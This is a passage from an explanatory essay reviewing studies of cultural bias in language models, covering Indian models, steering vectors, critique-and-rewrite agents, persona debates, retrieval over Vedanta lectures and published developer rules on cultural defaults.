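Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India. There were 46 of these, so the changes of two or three points amount to about one question each. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Indian developers, because the original models in the table are the finished chat versions, while the Indian teams often started from versions that had not yet been through post-training. Some of the loss may therefore come from weaker general post-training.

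On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35%, while the model it was built from scored 61%, a difference of seven or eight questions. One question was whether Emily could pass the salt using only her left hand at a gathering in India. The original model correctly answered no, but Sarvam-M answered yes.

Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. All the general models they could test leaned towards American opinion, as did three of the six Indian models. The other three were close to neutral, but a model answering almost at random would also look neutral, and two of them, Airavata and Gajendra, scored near chance on the etiquette questions. When the researchers asked the questions in the standard way, the average American was closer to India on the map of values than any of the Indian models was.

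Matching public opinion is also a debatable goal. About 53% of the Indians surveyed said military rule would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", an answer that only 63% of Americans gave. An Indian developer might reasonably prefer that answer to one that matched the survey. In the writing experiment, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali first where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, so local training evidently had some effect.

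The researchers think a little training on Indian text can't outweigh pretraining on the Western web. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, for instance, machine-translated English training examples into Indian languages. A translated example about Thanksgiving teaches a model to describe an American dinner in Hindi. This explanation fits the experiment with pictures, in which Chinese text helped most during pretraining, and the finding in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that AceGPT did not move towards Arab values after post-training on Arabic text. But Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently trained from scratch, still leaned American, so local pretraining doesn't guarantee Indian defaults either. All six Indian models are small, and nobody has yet run the same comparison on a large one.

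### Knowledge that a model does not use

Pumpkins in Japan are usually green. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues measured how common this difference is in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to choose between an American option and a local one, such as two first names or two cities. They compared the share of local answers when the prompt's language was the only clue to the place with the share when an English prompt began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

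Naming the country usually raised the share by more than 10 percentage points. The rise was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 37 for the much smaller 8B version, and 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. A local word at the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, had a similar effect. Someone who mentions a *mundavalya* when asking about weddings may therefore get a Maharashtrian answer without naming Maharashtra.

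This remedy is free and available to everyone, but it has two drawbacks. When Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, the stories were more alike when the prompt named a country. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, though only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A model used as a judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical. A user who mentions living in Istanbul may get fewer American names but more stereotyped details, such as carpets.

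Naming the country also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues told models to answer as an average person in India. The accuracy gap between questions about the United States and questions about India narrowed only from 16.1 points to 14.4, and accuracy fell on both sets. The questions were already about particular countries, so the instruction added no new information.

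Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for where in Gemma 2 9B naming the country makes a difference. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. For each layer, they ran the model on a prompt that named the country, copied the last token's numbers from that layer, and pasted them into a run on a prompt that didn't name it.

Pasting activations from the other prompt at an early layer changed little, because later layers overwrote them. Pasting them at a very late layer reproduced the other prompt's answer. One prompt labelled its options with numbers and the other with letters, so the researchers could tell a copied answer from a change in which option the model chose. When they pasted activations between about layers 23 and 30, the model kept its own prompt's labels but switched to the local answer. Information about culture was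 apparently taking effect in those layers.

This suggested a method called steering, which aims to get the local answer without naming the country. The researchers averaged the numbers at one layer over many prompts that named a country, then subtracted the average over the same prompts without it. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. While the model writes, the software replaces each list of numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. In an invented example with lists of two numbers, suppose the averages are (2, 5) with the country and (1, 3) without it. Then *v* is (1, 2), and at a strength of 2 a list of (4, 1) becomes (6, 5).

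The table shows the percentage of local answers on the four sets of questions:

| Questions | Language only | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 |
| First names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 |
| Questions written by a model | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| *CulturalBench* | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

Steering worked well for cities but barely helped on *CulturalBench*, where people wrote and checked the questions. Each item had two options, one of them American, so the vector may have partly taught the model to avoid the American one. Steering also improved results on a further test with options from several cultures, so avoidance is less likely to be the full explanation.

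Steered stories were more varied than those from prompts that named the country. In Turkish, the similarity between stories was 0.434 with the country named, 0.411 with steering and 0.396 with neither. A model judge rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture, but no Turkish or Bengali readers checked this. Steering requires access to the model's internal numbers, so users of commercial chatbots can't do it.

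### Agents that criticise and rewrite

Wan and colleagues found that models wrote American interviewers as insiders and most others as outsiders. They tested whether this was because the models were unfamiliar with other cultures or unaware of what fairness requires. They first gave GPT-4o the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit before it wrote each script, but this did not reduce the bias. Written guidelines, such as avoiding stereotypes and asking open questions, did reduce it, which the researchers take as evidence for the second explanation.

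That conclusion is too strong, because a remedy can work without correcting the original cause, as a painkiller does. The passages' failure is also unsurprising, since an encyclopedia article on Zambia doesn't contain information about where the reporter comes from.

They also built three systems of agents, which are models that carry out separate steps of a task. In the first and simplest, one agent reviews and rewrites its own script. In the second, one agent criticises and another rewrites. In the third, an agent plans its changes, rewrites the script and checks it again, for up to three rounds. Across the five models, the first system cut the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by 61% on average, and the second by 63%. They report results for the third system only on GPT-4o, where it cut the gap by 78%.

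The shares behind these figures are less encouraging. This is the percentage of GPT-4o's scripts with an outsider interviewer, based on about 50 scripts per country:

| Method | United States | India | Average of the nine others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.0 | 40.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Guidelines | 48.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 36.9 |
| One agent | 71.7 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 12.7 |
| Critic and rewriter | 65.9 | 91.3 | 87.4 | 21.5 |
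| Planning | 80.4 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 12.5 |

(The paper gives the first gap as 56.3, which doesn't match its own shares, but the difference hardly affects the result.) With planning, the interviewer was an outsider more often in every country. An Indian reader who disliked the foreign tone of the original scripts would find it in more than twice as many of the new ones. The planning agent's instructions help explain this, because they list "insider positioning" as a fault to look for. The agent removed it, which improved the score.

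The judge may also have rewarded surface changes. In a printed example about the Japanese festival of Obon, the critic's feedback included adding an opening statement of the interview's purpose. A reporter who starts by explaining why they have come sounds like a visitor, whatever the rest of the interview is like. The feedback also included adding questions about whether people celebrate Obon differently across regions and how the customs have changed. Those questions would improve almost any account of a festival, but the benchmark does not score such improvements directly.

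More agents did not always help. On Qwen2.5, the guidelines alone cut the gap from 55.0 points to 9.9, while the single agent left it at 19.0.

### A debate between five personas

Tan and colleagues define their agents by culture rather than by job. They use the same model for five personas: a city planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own to find common ground. A final step combines the results. The whole process takes eleven calls to the model instead of one.

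Eight model judges decided whether each answer favoured a particular culture. For GPT-4o in English, they found no bias in 47.6% of ordinary answers and 57.6% of debated ones. When a panel of judges with cultural personas voted, the shares were 69% and 86%.

The judges disagreed so much that the averages mean little. GLM4 passed 99% of the ordinary answers, while Llama 70B passed 10% of the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 rated the answers worse after the debate, passing 21% compared with 30% before. Voting hides this disagreement without resolving it, and a tie that includes "no bias" counts as no bias.

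When Qwen 32B was the judge, the pass rate rose from 53% after one round of debate to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three. The researchers suspect that the third round removed useful detail.

The main risk for festivals is smoothing, because the agents are instructed to turn culture-specific details into general principles. An answer such as "people everywhere mark the new year with food, family and light" favours nobody and would presumably pass, but the reader learns nothing from it about any particular festival. The method can also add variety, since one debated answer about food included *mansaf*, a Jordanian lamb dish, and *ugali*, an East African maize porridge. But one engineer in Chennai still has to represent all of South Asia, and the caterer's listed values are family honour, tradition, religious duty and hospitality. Because the method tries to reduce stereotypes using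 five agents that are themselves stereotypes, it needs careful checking.

### Looking it up

Retrieval changes the text a model receives before it answers. For *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, Priyanka Mandikal used more than 750 hours of recorded talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk who teaches Advaita at the Vedanta Society of New York. Software transcribed the talks and divided them into about 25,000 passages. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

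Five computational linguists and three people who had studied the philosophy compared the answers generated with retrieval to those GPT-4 Turbo gave without it. They preferred the answers with retrieval 81% of the time and rated them as more factual, complete and specific, though slightly harder to understand.

Finding the right passage was difficult because general search software confuses Sanskrit terms. An improved version gave each passage a score weighted 0.2 for similarity in meaning to the question and 0.8 for matching the question's key terms. It also lengthened or trimmed passages around those terms. On 25 questions, the average correctness rating rose from 0.61 to 0.86 out of 1.

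The test favoured retrieval. Some questions were about stories the monk had told in his talks, which a model without retrieval was unlikely to know. The three experts are also closely associated with the Vedanta Society, so they were judging how well each system repeated their own tradition. Retrieval also introduced errors, such as misheard Sanskrit words and false answers based on a stray phrase in a passage.

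Even a perfect version would give every user one teacher's reading of one school. A devotee of Krishna who asks about the Gita would get an Advaita answer. One Bangladeshi interviewee complained of the opposite, a lean towards devotional stories. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, such a system can name its source, so the reader knows whose view it is. Retrieval failed in the interview experiment, but that doesn't contradict this result, since extra passages can correct a fact about a festival without changing who seems to be speaking.

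### What developers say they want

Two developers have published general rules that bear on what a model should do when the user names no culture. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets an objective point of view as the default. Its 2025 versions required models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject in a way that their supporters would recognise, and to give each view space in proportion to its support and evidence. This would rule out an answer about yoga that mentions only exercise. For Diwali, the two requirements could conflict, because a short answer that gives each group space according to its size might leave out the Jains, who would then not recognise their festival.

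Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to describing the problem. It says Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also calls for balanced information and neutral wording on contested questions, which would rule out the words "still" and "free" in the invented sentence about arranged marriage. Neither rule settles whether an answer about Diwali should explain what a diya is, or whose story it should tell first.
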